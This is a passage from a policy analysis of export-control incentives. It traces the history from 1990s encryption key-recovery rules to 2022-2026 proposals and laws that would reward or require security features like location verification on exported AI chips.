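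Eleven interviews conducted more than 20 years later are thin evidence, and former lobbyists may overrate their own influence. But Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired the administration's committee on encryption, had no such reason to overrate industry's influence and still called it the biggest factor. Jarvis and Martin are less convincing on why the government freed nearly all encryption exports in 1999, because they treat the policy as over by around late 1997. In May 1999 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that encryption source code was speech and that the export rules violated the First Amendment. Several interviewees dismissed the lawsuits, but this one may have affected the 1999 decision.

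Foreign competition would have mattered much less if customers had wanted key recovery. Ira Rubinstein, a lawyer at Microsoft, predicted that the government's rules would make overseas customers suspicious of American software. A German company had little reason to choose a product that American police might be able to unlock when it could buy one that they couldn't. Rubinstein argued that more people would use key recovery if buyers could switch it on or off, but a criminal would presumably switch it off.

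The administration hoped to solve this by persuading other governments to adopt key recovery too. But the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, said in 1997 only that national policies "may" allow lawful access to encrypted data, and the European Commission expressed strong reservations. Without an international agreement, American companies that added key recovery risked losing customers to foreign companies that didn't. Location verification on AI chips could meet the same resistance, since it mainly benefits the government that controls the exports.

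### The security objection

Many cryptographers thought key recovery would make everyone's data less safe. A thief normally has to steal each user's key separately, but anyone who breaks into a key recovery center may get thousands at once. The center also has to hand keys over quickly when police ask, so it can't just lock them in a vault. In May 1997 a group of prominent cryptographers and computer scientists warned that such systems would be costly and create new ways to steal data. EPIC, a privacy group, pointed out that the National Research Council had also called the risks of this kind of encryption "considerable" and advised the government not to promote it.

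Stephen Walker, the president of TIS, replied that the critics would be right only in the worst case, in which key recovery depended on a much larger system for managing everyone's keys. Walker was selling key recovery technology, but his distinction is fair, because a company that keeps spare keys to its own files takes a smaller risk than a country that builds a system for everyone. The government wanted something closer to the large system.

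Jarvis and Martin think the technical arguments had at most a minor effect, because officials could accept some extra risk in return for catching criminals. This may be true of the officials, but customers had to bear the risk and got little of the benefit. The warnings also gave customers a respectable reason to refuse key recovery.

### Paying for plans

The offer gave companies the first reward too early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company can earn an extra $15 million from two years of 56-bit exports. Finishing key recovery would cost $20 million and bring in a further $30 million from exports with longer keys. If a plan and a little progress are enough to satisfy officials, the company gets the $15 million without building the system. Because it would also get the $30 million if the government lifted the restriction, finishing the work is worthwhile only if the company thinks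 the restriction has more than a two-in-three chance of surviving.

A company in this position has a reason to sign up and then lobby against the restriction. Netscape promised to develop key recovery to get its export approval, while its executives lobbied for bills that would have sharply limited the government's power to restrict encryption exports. Jim Bidzos, who ran the encryption company RSA Data Security, joined the key recovery alliance but, in the New York Times, compared the government's proposal to handing over the keys to people's whole lives. He later said some members only wanted to avoid a flat refusal, while others really wanted to help. Jarvis and Martin conclude that nobody knows how many companies meant to keep their promises.

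Jarvis and Martin mention no company that lost its permission for missing a milestone, although the six-month renewals should have caught companies that did nothing. After the first two years, the government stopped asking about milestones. Officials who had presented the number of approved plans as a success would also have been embarrassed to cancel many of them.

Still, better timing of the rewards would probably not have saved the policy. The second reward, unlimited key length, was already a pull incentive, since a company received it only for a finished product. If foreign customers had wanted key recovery, companies would have had good reason to finish their products quickly and claim the reward. The early reward helps explain why so many companies signed up and did so little, but the lack of willing customers better explains why the government had to give in.

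### The encryption rule of 2016

Twenty years later, the government offered relief from export controls for encryption that kept everyone else out. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) changed the rules for sensitive technical data. The bureau (BIS) is the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. Previously, an American engineering firm that stored controlled designs on a cloud server in Ireland might have been exporting them. Since September 2016 this hasn't counted as an export if the firm meets these conditions:

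- The data is unclassified, and the firm encrypts it before it crosses a border.
- The data stays encrypted until it reaches the intended recipient's own secure network, and no third party gets the means to decrypt it.
- The encryption meets a federal standard called FIPS 140-2 or works at least as well.
- The firm doesn't deliberately store the data in Russia or in certain other countries, such as those under a US arms embargo.

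The firm can use this exemption without a license or anyone's approval. But the exemption covers only data that the firm actually protects, so a plan to protect data isn't enough. The firm also wants to encrypt the designs to keep competitors from stealing them. The government already used FIPS 140-2 when it bought encryption, so BIS had a ready-made test. Some companies asked BIS to accept any "commercially reasonable" standard instead, and it refused.

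In rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, presents this rule as a successful precedent for rewarding secure AI chips. Burga writes that the rule's success led the State Department to adopt a similar one for military technology, and that all major American cloud companies now offer services that meet the standard.

The first claim is mostly wrong about the order of events. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2015) described similar proposals from the Commerce and State Departments in June 2015, more than a year before the Commerce rule took effect. The State Department's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2019) confirms that the State rule began as one of these proposals. The department modeled the rule's structure on the Commerce rule, and it took effect only in March 2020, after companies had repeatedly asked when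 it was coming. So the Commerce rule may have helped the State rule advance, but its success can't have been the reason the State Department proposed its own.

Cloud companies offer suitable tools, but customers can still use them wrongly. Microsoft's *Why ITAR Compliance Matters in the Cloud* says that customers who hold their own keys satisfy the State Department's requirement about the means of decryption. But Microsoft's *Export Administration Regulations (EAR)* says customers are responsible for designing applications that meet the Commerce rule, and that Microsoft doesn't check those applications. One expert quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Exporters Should Be Very Careful of Misusing New End-to-End Encryption Carve-Out* (2020) warned that proper end-to-end encryption is probably harder than companies expect. An ordinary cloud service doesn't qualify if the provider holds the key,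 even if the service encrypts everything.

Cloud companies had another reason to adopt the standard. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, links its approved encryption to FedRAMP, the program that sets security requirements for cloud services used by federal agencies. A company that wanted government customers would have needed much of the same technology even without an export rule.

The 2016 rule probably led some exporters to encrypt their data more carefully or keep control of their own keys, because they then did not have to apply for licenses. But the encryption it rewarded already existed, so the rule is weak evidence that a promise of easier exports can get companies to invent a security feature.

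## AI chips: proposals to grant wider exports to chips with security features

Between 2022 and 2025 the US government repeatedly widened its limits on AI chip exports, which gave it more market access to offer chipmakers. In October 2022 it imposed broad limits on sales to China. A year later it began requiring licenses for dozens of other countries that it suspected of passing chips on to China, according to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024). Tao Burga writes on rebuilding.tech that by 2025 some form of restriction applied to all but 18 countries.

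Export limits spread to more countries because smugglers got around them. In one reported case, a smuggler set up a shell company in Malaysia, ordered 2,400 AI chips from a reseller, installed them in a local data center to fool inspectors, and then shipped them to China. A shell company costs a few thousand dollars to set up, and officials can take years to expose and blacklist it. Since neither exporters nor officials can reliably tell who has a chip after export, the government restricts whole countries, which hurts many honest buyers.

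Chipmakers also have reason to expect further limits. AI chips and algorithms keep improving, so developers need less hardware each year to build a model with a given dangerous ability. CNAS argues that the controls must therefore keep expanding to stay equally effective. This means the government can offer companies protection from future limits as well as relief from present ones. In October 2023 BIS requested ideas for hardware that would limit the training of large models with worrying abilities, and wrote that chips with such hardware "could then be exempted" from the controls.

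The US government has more leverage over AI chips than it had over encryption in the 1990s, when foreign customers could choose among hundreds of products made outside the United States. The supply chain for the most advanced AI chips runs through a small number of allied countries, as CNAS's earlier report, *Secure, Governable Chips*, points out. But this leverage may shrink, because broad export limits encourage foreign companies to develop their own chips.

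### Advance export market commitments

In that earlier report, published in January 2024, Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed "advance export market commitments", which are promises the Commerce Department could make to companies that build the right features. The department could agree not to extend export controls to new countries. It could be more lenient with license applications for lower-risk customers in China, which it normally presumes it will deny. Or it could replace broad limits with narrower ones on particular users and uses.

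A promise to leave a whole country unrestricted would be a poor incentive if it covered every chip. If Nvidia built the security features and the government left Vietnam unrestricted as a reward, its rival AMD could sell there too without building them, much as a careless factory in Cambodia shared in the national quota bonus. A separate recommendation in the CNAS report avoids this problem, because the department would license each device for different places according to its security features.

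The main proposed feature is a hardened security module on every high-performance data center AI chip. The module would check that the chip's software and firmware are genuine and up to date. It could also require an operating license, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. If either check failed, the module would stop the chip from working. A smuggled chip would therefore become useless once its license ran out, unless the smuggler could disable the module. The design also includes remote attestation, which lets an outsider confirm facts about a chip, such as what software it is running.

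Stopping the smuggler from disabling the module is the hard part. Phones and data centers already use similar modules, but manufacturers don't usually design them to resist a skilled attacker who can take the chip apart. CNAS estimated that leading companies could solve this in 18 months to four years. They could first make chips tamper-evident, so that an inspector would see signs of interference, and make later generations tamper-proof, so that inspections would matter less.

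The protection a chip needs depends on where it is exported. The report recommended that the Commerce Department study who might attack the security features in each export setting and set its requirements accordingly. A chipmaker could then earn access to less demanding markets with an early version of the features and to more demanding ones with a better version. This would bring in some revenue before the four years were up. It would also improve on the 1996 key recovery offer, which rewarded plans, by rewarding only features that already worked.

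The report's analogy with advance market commitments for vaccines is fairly loose. The makers of the pneumococcal vaccine had a committed fund and a product already far along in development. A chipmaker would have to begin up to four years of research with no such fund, only an official commitment about future export rules.

### Checking where a chip is

Location verification needs much less new engineering than a tamper-proof module. In the most common design, a server at a known place sends a short message, or ping, to the chip and times the reply. No signal can travel faster than light, so the delay sets a maximum distance between them:

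distance ≤ speed of light × delay / 2

If a chip responds to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it must be within 1,500 kilometers, which rules out mainland China. A slow response proves little, because a busy network can delay a reply from a nearby chip. This location check therefore needs servers fairly close to where the chips are supposed to be.

Burga estimates that the method can locate a chip to within tens to hundreds of miles, which protects the customer's privacy but limits what officials can learn. That is precise enough to tell Malaysia from China, but perhaps not Hanoi from the Chinese side of the border, around 100 miles away. An owner can also take a chip offline. Officials then wouldn't know where it had gone, but they would know to ask about it. Burga thinks faking the replies for thousands of chips would be very difficult for anyone except a state-backed attacker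 with physical access to them.

A Chinese company can also rent a chip over the internet while the chip stays where it should be. BIS had held since 2009 that providing computing power this way wasn't subject to its export rules, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Location verification wouldn't prevent such rentals, so it can replace only the part of an export restriction that guards against smuggling.

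CNAS cites an estimate that a software version would cost less than $1 million to develop. A large chipmaker would probably not need the promise of a new market to fund that. A more likely obstacle is that customers dislike being checked, or that the company expects to lose sales to buyers who would fail the check.

At the end of November 2026, Nvidia said that cloud providers outside the United States that specialize in AI, known as neoclouds, would have to use its tool for verifying the identity and location of its chips, so that BIS could audit them. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was about to face questions in Congress about export controls. The announcement mentioned no new export permission in return. Political pressure seems to have been enough to make Nvidia impose the requirement, at least for a tool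 that it already had.

### A lower cap for chips without the features

In a December 2024 CNAS paper, Fist, Burga and Vivek Chilukuri noted that companies needed a license to export AI chips to countries such as Vietnam and the United Arab Emirates, with a presumption of approval. They suggested keeping this presumption for chips with secure location verification and presuming denial for chips without it. Unlike the original offer, this would let a company that built the feature keep its existing markets but not gain new ones.

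Burga worked out a more detailed version in 2025. It would amend a license exception called Low Processing Performance (LPP), which let a company in a partly restricted country receive up to the equivalent of about 1,700 of Nvidia's H100 chips each year without a license. LPP set no limit for the country as a whole, so a smuggler could get more chips by setting up more companies.

Burga would lower the limit in countries that the government trusted less or suspected of diverting chips. These include India, Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand, along with countries on two existing lists drawn up over national security and missile technology. Taiwan would not be among them. A buyer in one of these countries could still receive the old amount if the chips had a new "High Security" certificate:

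| | Chips without a certificate | Certified chips |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit for each buyer | About 200 H100s or equivalent | About 1,700 H100s or equivalent |
| Value at $25,000 a chip | $5 million | $42.5 million |
| Shell companies needed to buy 1,700 chips in a year | 9 | 1 |

Certification would let a chipmaker sell each buyer up to $37.5 million more a year without a license. Certification would be worth less to the company than the profit on those sales, because the company could still apply for a license to make them. It would spare the company the delay and the risk of refusal, so the certificate would be worth very little if BIS approved most licenses quickly.

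The last row of the table is a problem for the proposal. Burga expects the lower limit to make large-scale smuggling much harder, but a smuggler who can set up one shell company for a few thousand dollars can probably set up nine, at little cost compared with $42.5 million worth of chips. Nine companies would give officials more chances to notice something odd. But a smuggler would choose the uncertified chips, so the security features would catch few smugglers unless BIS also got better at spotting related buyers.

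### How certification would work

BIS would issue the certificates together with other agencies, such as the Defense Department and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A company would apply once for each chip model, and approval would cover every identical chip. This would be less work than an existing procedure in which BIS reviews each shipment separately.

The company would have to prove that its features worked. It could hire independent evaluators, pay outsiders who find flaws, or introduce a feature gradually and monitor how well it works. Burga puts the burden on the company because BIS is short of money and staff, and because chipmakers know far more about their products. This is sensible, but an evaluator whom the company chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient, so BIS would still need enough experts to recognize a weak test.

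Burga's draft rule sets goals and lets companies choose how to meet them. To earn a certificate, a chip must do at least one of the following:

- From 60 days after publication, let the exporter and BIS check regularly that it hasn't moved to a forbidden destination.
- From 10 months after publication, become much less useful for forbidden purposes, especially for training advanced AI models. It might need a renewable license to run at full speed, for example, or have limits on how quickly it can exchange data with other chips.

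In either case, the features must also resist tampering or reveal it, and must be costly to get around.

Because the draft joins the two options with "and/or", a company could earn the full 1,700-chip limit with location verification and some protection against tampering. It would get no further reward for building the second kind of feature, which needs much more research but would make a smuggled chip less valuable. BIS could fix this by setting a higher limit for chips that do both, and Burga says the limit for certified chips could be higher or lower than 1,700.

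Leaving the decision to BIS avoids having to write a precise specification for technology that doesn't exist yet. But a company can't be sure what will satisfy the officials until it has spent the money. The same uncertainty made the FDA commissioner's discretionary vouchers a poor reason to start developing a drug. Burga would reduce this uncertainty by giving faster approval to features that BIS has accepted before, and by using a fixed test for simpler features such as location checks. A NIST standard already defines four levels of security for secure processors, though CNAS says that NIST and industry still have to find and fill its gaps before applying it to AI chips.

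Companies would report to BIS regularly on whether certified chips still met the terms, and would have to tell it immediately about any evidence of successful tampering. BIS could revoke the certificate of a chip model whose features no longer met the requirements. Revocation would cut future sales but leave chips already sold in place. The threat of it would give a company a strong reason to build the feature well, but also a strong reason to keep quiet about any flaw it found later. Rewarding outside researchers for reporting flaws would help, since they have nothing to lose by doing so.

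### Why Burga would tighten the rules first

Burga would not offer wider exports to China or Russia in return for security features, because a determined government might defeat any of them. The January 2024 report left open the possibility of including lower-risk customers in China. Burga's position looks safer for now, because a Chinese buyer would have the chips in its own building and could get help from the state, and American inspectors would have trouble visiting. But leaving out China also makes the reward smaller, since it is probably the most valuable market closed by the limits.

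Elsewhere, Burga limits the danger by tightening the rules for ordinary chips instead of loosening them for secure ones. In an example with invented numbers, 50 buyers in the riskier countries each import as many chips as they can without a license. Together they could import 85,000 a year under the old limit. If no company earned a certificate, the total would fall to 10,000 under the new limit. If every chip had a certificate and the security features turned out to be worthless, imports would only return to 85,000.

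This is a good argument for the whole package compared with doing nothing, but a weaker one for the certificate itself. If the government was prepared to lower the limit to 200 chips anyway, certifying chips with worthless features would let in 75,000 more chips than lowering the limit alone. So the features need to work even under Burga's proposal.

The package is unattractive to chipmakers, although it may give them as strong an incentive to build the feature as a new market of the same size would. The incentive depends on how much more a company can sell with a certificate than without one. But a company that builds the feature ends up roughly where it started, minus the cost of the work, while a company that doesn't loses sales. Chipmakers would therefore have good reason to lobby against the lower limit before anyone built the feature.

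Burga also considers requiring the features. He thinks this would be reasonable for location verification, which is the Chip Security Act's approach, but that a general mandate could force companies to install features that aren't yet commercially viable. The distinction makes sense, because a reward is most useful for the harder features, where nobody knows in advance what will work or how much it will slow the chip down. However, the draft certificate does least to encourage these features.

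### A location condition that never took effect

BIS briefly adopted a condition of this kind in its AI Diffusion Rule, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), published on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule set up worldwide licensing for advanced chips, with different treatment for different groups of countries, and added controls on the weights of some advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training).

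The rule offered data center operators a status called National Validated End User, which would make it easier to import chips. According to Burga, an applicant had to be able to verify that its chips hadn't left the country they were meant for, and the rule listed delay-based location verification as one possible method.

The reward in this case went to the buyer. This could have addressed a weakness of the 1990s encryption policy, which gave foreign customers little reason to want key recovery. A data center operator that needed location checks to get its chips would have looked for a supplier that offered such checks. But the operator could propose another method of verification, so a chipmaker couldn't count on the demand.

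This approach was never tested. Companies were due to start complying with most of the rule on May 15, 2025, and with the rest in January 2026, according to *Tougher export controls, new license exceptions aim to protect AI*. In May 2025, after protests from industry and partner countries, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. For the next year and a half, companies couldn't tell which parts still applied, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

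### The rule of November 2026

The replacement took effect on November 19, 2026, and formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. It removed several of the old license exceptions, and the only surviving one that Morrison Foerster mentions is for chip manufacturing. The LPP exception, which the Diffusion Rule created, is therefore almost certainly gone, and Burga's plan would have to be based on a new rule.

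BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closes much of the gap that let Chinese companies rent chips abroad. Exporters now need a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides computing power equal to roughly 760 H100s or more to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already served such customers have 90 days to get a license.

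The rule also requires licenses for exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. The first four were on Burga's list. The government has now tightened controls on many of the countries Burga had in mind, and by more than a lower limit would have.

It did not, however, tie relief to the security of the chip. The exemptions that BIS sets out in the rule's summary depend on who the buyer is or what the chips are for:

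| License requirement | Who or what is exempt |
|---|---|
| Exports to the five countries | Buyers with headquarters or an ultimate parent company in the United States, if the exporter files reports |
| Data centers serving companies from China and other embargoed countries | Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops and social media companies |

A Malaysian company therefore needs a license even to buy chips with excellent location verification, while an American company's data center in Malaysia can receive chips without that feature and without a license. BIS reviews applications under the data center rule case by case, so officials could give some weight to a security feature. But a chipmaker can hardly plan four years of research around that possibility.

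Headquarters is a practical test because BIS can look up a company's parent much more easily than it can judge whether a chip resists tampering, and because American companies are easier to punish if they break the rules. But the exemption gives chipmakers no reason to improve their products. It mainly helps American cloud companies compete with local ones.

The new license requirements give the government something to offer in return for security features. BIS could exempt certified chips from the license for the five countries. It could also promise them protection from future limits, which has value because the Commerce Secretary can add more countries to the list. But an exemption would now loosen rules already in force, so Burga's assurance that exports could be no riskier than before would no longer hold. BIS could have kept that assurance by including the exemption in the rule from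 the start. It issued the rule without first asking for comments, but is accepting them until January 19, 2027.

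## AI chips: what the United States asked for in return for exports in 2025 and 2026

In 2025 and 2026, the US government let Nvidia sell AI chips to China in return for a share of the revenue, and it let a company in Abu Dhabi buy advanced chips after the company had cut many of its ties with China. These bargains had little in common with the proposals from CNAS and Burga, and neither required a chipmaker to build a security feature. Meanwhile, Congress worked on the Chip Security Act, which would make some check against smuggling a condition of exporting any advanced chips.

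### A chip designed around the limits

When the United States tightened its limits on AI chips in October 2023, Nvidia designed the H20 to fit just inside them. The limits mainly concerned computing speed, so Nvidia gave the H20 about a seventh of the H100's computing power but slightly faster memory. This made it poor for training large models but good for running them. The design was legal, unlike Volkswagen's software, but it shows how closely a company will fit a product to a published threshold when a large market depends on it.

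In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a license to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments because the chip had no other obvious market. It had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter before the restriction, and it expected to lose about $8 billion of sales in the next quarter.

In July 2025 the government agreed to let Nvidia resume selling its H20 chip in China. In August President Trump said that Nvidia would give the government 15 percent of its revenue from those sales, down from the 20 percent he had first asked for. AMD accepted the same terms for a similar chip.

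The deal looks a lot like hold-up. Nvidia had already paid to design the chip and written off the stock, so keeping 85 percent of the revenue was much better than making no sales. A company that had just spent $200 million on a security feature would be in the same weak position if the government then also asked for a share of its sales. The deal was also legally doubtful, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the 2018 export control law forbids charging a fee for a license application.

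Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the H20, which left the American permission with little value to Nvidia. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* describes how China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025, weeks after the American reversal, over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the chips. The regulator cited claims by American experts that the chips could track users' locations or shut down remotely. Nvidia denied that they had any backdoor. It sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025.

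### The terms for the H200

In December 2025 Trump offered China a much better chip, the H200, which has more than six times the H20's computing power. BIS set out the terms in January 2026. It would consider applications case by case instead of presuming that it would deny them, provided that the exporter and the buyer met several conditions:

| Kind of condition | H20, August 2025 | H200, from January 2026 |
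|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 15 percent of sales in China | 25 percent, through a tariff |
| Volume | None announced | China gets no more than half the volume that American customers get, and the exporter certifies that American supply is sufficient |
| Testing | None announced | An independent laboratory in the United States confirms the chip's performance |
| Security | None announced | The buyer shows that it has adequate security procedures, including checks on its customers, and doesn't use the chips for military purposes |

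The testing condition also helped the government collect its share. Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan, so they would normally go to China without passing through the United States. Sending them to an American laboratory brings them into the country, where the government can charge a 25 percent import tariff instead of taxing an export.

The test does very little for safety. The laboratory checks only that the chip is no more powerful than the license allows, so protection against tampering doesn't affect the result. The volume limit also has more to do with supply than with security. It rises with American purchases, so it mostly gives American customers priority.

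The security conditions come closest to what CNAS and Burga wanted, but they apply to the buyer's conduct. BIS would have trouble checking that conduct inside China, and a Chinese company might be unable to refuse if its government wanted to use the chips. Nvidia could meet every condition with an unmodified chip it had been selling since 2024.

The revenue condition may even have made a later bargain over security harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a chip sells for $30,000, of which $18,000 is profit. A 25 percent charge on the price takes $7,500, or about 42 percent of the profit. Access to a market that was worth $1 billion to the company before the charge would then be worth about $583 million. In the first section's example, a security feature costs $200 million and has an 80 percent chance of passing the government's test. To justify building it, the company would now need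 to be 43 percent sure that the government will keep its promise, up from 25 percent.

The size of these sales suggests that the government could have asked for more than money. Location checks, for example, would need a cheap firmware update and a worldwide network of 100 to 500 servers. CSIS expects the network to cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year, which Nvidia would surely have paid for access to a market worth billions of dollars a quarter. The government could have required the checks on chips that Nvidia sold outside China, though they would have been of little use on chips it knew were going to China.

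### China's own conditions

American permission again brought few sales at first. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). More Chinese buyers were getting American licenses by then (Li 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*), so a shortage of licenses was not the main obstacle. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed BIS staff to approve the sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

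The main obstacle was Beijing, which had blocked imports of the H200. In August it began to allow them case by case, and ByteDance and Tencent received the first deliveries. Reportedly, each company's American license covered up to 100,000 chips, but China required most of them to stay outside the mainland (James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). According to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, that meant Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them. James adds that Chinese chipmakers had by then captured much of the market.

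Sales then picked up briefly. Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said on November 17 that the company had sold $2.4 billion worth of the chips to China in its latest quarter and then stopped shipping them (AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, 2026). Nvidia also left Chinese data center revenue out of its next forecast (Betz, *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval*, 2026). In early December the United States was still willing to license H200s for China case by case (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026).

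A government that promises access to a foreign market can lift only its own restrictions, and the foreign government may still block the product. If there is a 50% chance that it will, the promise is worth about half as much. This matters less for offers covering India or Malaysia, whose governments want American chips, than for those covering China, which is trying to do without them.

### What G42 changed to get chips

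The clearest change in a company's behavior came from a buyer, G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. G42 had used Huawei equipment and invested in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared it would pass advanced technology to China.

In late 2023 G42 said it was phasing out Chinese hardware. Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the company had to choose between American and Chinese partners. By early 2024 its investment fund said it had sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. That April Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42, and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, joined G42's board. The two companies also signed a binding security agreement, which they had worked out in consultation with the American and Emirati governments.

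The chips came later and in stages. Microsoft, which runs its own data centers in the Emirates, received licenses first, including approval in September 2025 for the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorized G42 itself to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell-generation GB300 chips. It gave the same allowance to Humain, an AI company owned by Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund.

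The conditions cover three of the same four categories:

- **Revenue:** the government took no share of sales, but the Emirates agreed to invest in American data centers at least as large as those they were building at home. The Saudi approval came a day after the crown prince promised in Washington to raise his country's American investments to nearly $1 trillion, although the department didn't announce this as a condition.
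- **Volume:** each company could buy up to 35,000 chips. A preliminary deal reported in May 2025 would have let the Emirates import as many as 500,000 a year, so the government kept back most of the reward.
- **Security:** both companies had to meet what the department called "rigorous security and reporting requirements", without publishing the details.

The department announced no testing condition for either company.

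G42's case is fairly strong evidence that access to chips can change what a company does. G42 acted well before it got the chips, at some cost, and its chief executive said it did so because it had to choose sides. Microsoft's money was another attraction, but Microsoft was unlikely to invest while G42 was still close to Huawei. The demand also suited this kind of incentive, because G42 could decide for itself to remove Huawei's equipment and sell the shares it held, just as a Cambodian factory could decide to pay its workers properly, and outsiders could see much of the result.

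The G42 case is weaker evidence about research, because G42 already knew how to sell shares and buy different servers and so faced no risk of technical failure. Because the security requirements are unpublished, nobody outside the government can judge how well they work, and other chipmakers and buyers can't copy or prepare to meet them.

### The Chip Security Act

The *Chip Security Act*, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in May 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have location verification before they leave the United States or move within or between foreign countries. Companies would not gain access to a new market by adding this feature. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0 on March 26, 2026, according to Quiver Quantitative's *Bipartisan Bill Huizenga's Chip Security Act to Combat AI Chip Smuggling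 Passes*.

The committee's version is considerably looser. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blogger who admits to having no legal experience, quotes its main provisions and compares them with the original:

| | May 2025 bill | March 2026 committee version |
|---|---|---|
| First requirement | Within 180 days | Within one year |
| What it must do | Verify the chip's location | Show reliably whether someone has diverted the chip, as far as practicable |
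| Permitted methods | Software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms that verify location | Periodic on-site audits, location pings, or other methods that Commerce accepts |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Required within 180 days | Required within one year |
| Study of stronger features | Within one year | Within two years |
| If Commerce finds a stronger feature appropriate | It must require it | It may require it |
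| Latest date for stronger features | About three years after enactment | About four years after enactment, if ever |

The change from "must" to "may" in the second-to-last row is probably the most important. Under the original version, a chipmaker could expect a feature to become compulsory once the Commerce Department judged it appropriate. Under the later version, the department can endorse a feature without requiring it, which removes much of the pressure to do difficult research in advance.

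The wider choice of methods makes sense because some data centers keep their chips off the internet for security, and an inspector can count chips that no server can ping. But audits are easier to fool than pings. Rehman objects that "periodic" inspections needn't be random, so a company could move equipment before the auditors arrive. Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* describes an American smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly set up dummy servers at a warehouse and used hair dryers to move labels between machines. A dummy server with the right label might satisfy a hurried inspector, but it couldn't answer a ping that required a secret key stored in the real chip.

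So the law's effect would depend heavily on which method the Commerce Department chose. If the department accepted a yearly visit announced in advance, exporters could comply without adding anything to the chip.

In *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026), Congress's budget office, CBO, estimates that the bill would cost the government only $12 million through 2031, mostly to pay ten more employees at BIS. CBO also finds that most of the bill's requirements wouldn't legally count as mandates on business. Exporters already need a license for these chips and have no presumption of getting one, so new conditions on the license don't take away anything they were entitled to. In practice, though, such a condition would work almost like an order for a chipmaker that earns billions of dollars abroad.

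### From the committee to the defense bill

Huizenga offered another version in June 2026 as an amendment to the annual defense bill. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026) kept the one-year deadline but gave the Commerce Department still more freedom. The department would first study the options and report to Congress within 210 days. It would then have to require security mechanisms only to the extent that they were consistent with its own recommendations. It could set different requirements for different regions and companies, so it could, for example, demand pings in Malaysia but accept a signed statement in Japan. The amendment also made a rule on reporting suspected diversion optional.

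The amendment also said the department wouldn't have to require physical changes to a chip for location verification, or any feature that could hinder the chip's operation, such as a kill switch. The bill therefore wouldn't mandate the renewable operating license that CNAS proposed. The department might still require such a feature under its other powers, but the bill would give chipmakers no reason to expect it.

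Another clause would let the department waive the requirements if, among other things, they unduly harmed American competitiveness and the department's other powers couldn't deal with competing foreign chips. The department would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative analysis. Fear of foreign competitors ended the key recovery policy in the 1990s, and this clause would give chipmakers a formal way to raise the same concern.

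House leaders released the final text of the defense bill on December 8, 2026. Shepardson and Freifeld (2026) report in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* that it includes new requirements for companies to track their chips. The bill hadn't become law by December 9, but *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) described Congress as on track to pass it within days. If the bill became law that month and kept the one-year deadline from March and June, the first requirement would be due in December 2027.

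The same defense bill contains the AI Overwatch Act, which would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress power over exports of advanced chips. Blackwell is one generation ahead of the H200. According to Shepardson and Freifeld, the bill would also require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, which BIS had partly done in its November rule.

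While the ban lasted, a company could not gain the right to sell Blackwell chips in China by adding security features. That fits Burga's view that China should get no such offer. The ban would also prevent another deal like the one for the H200, in which a president trades access to a better chip for a share of the sales. It would not encourage research into security features unless the government offered to relax it for chips that had them.

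### Requirement or reward

The best argument for requiring every exported chip to answer pings is that smugglers would otherwise choose chips that don't, as they could under Burga's proposal. A requirement also protects careful companies from losing customers to rivals that skip the feature. *Why America Needs the Chip Security Act*, an advocacy paper from the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, cites an estimate that smugglers took 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and argues that location checks would let BIS approve more exports elsewhere.

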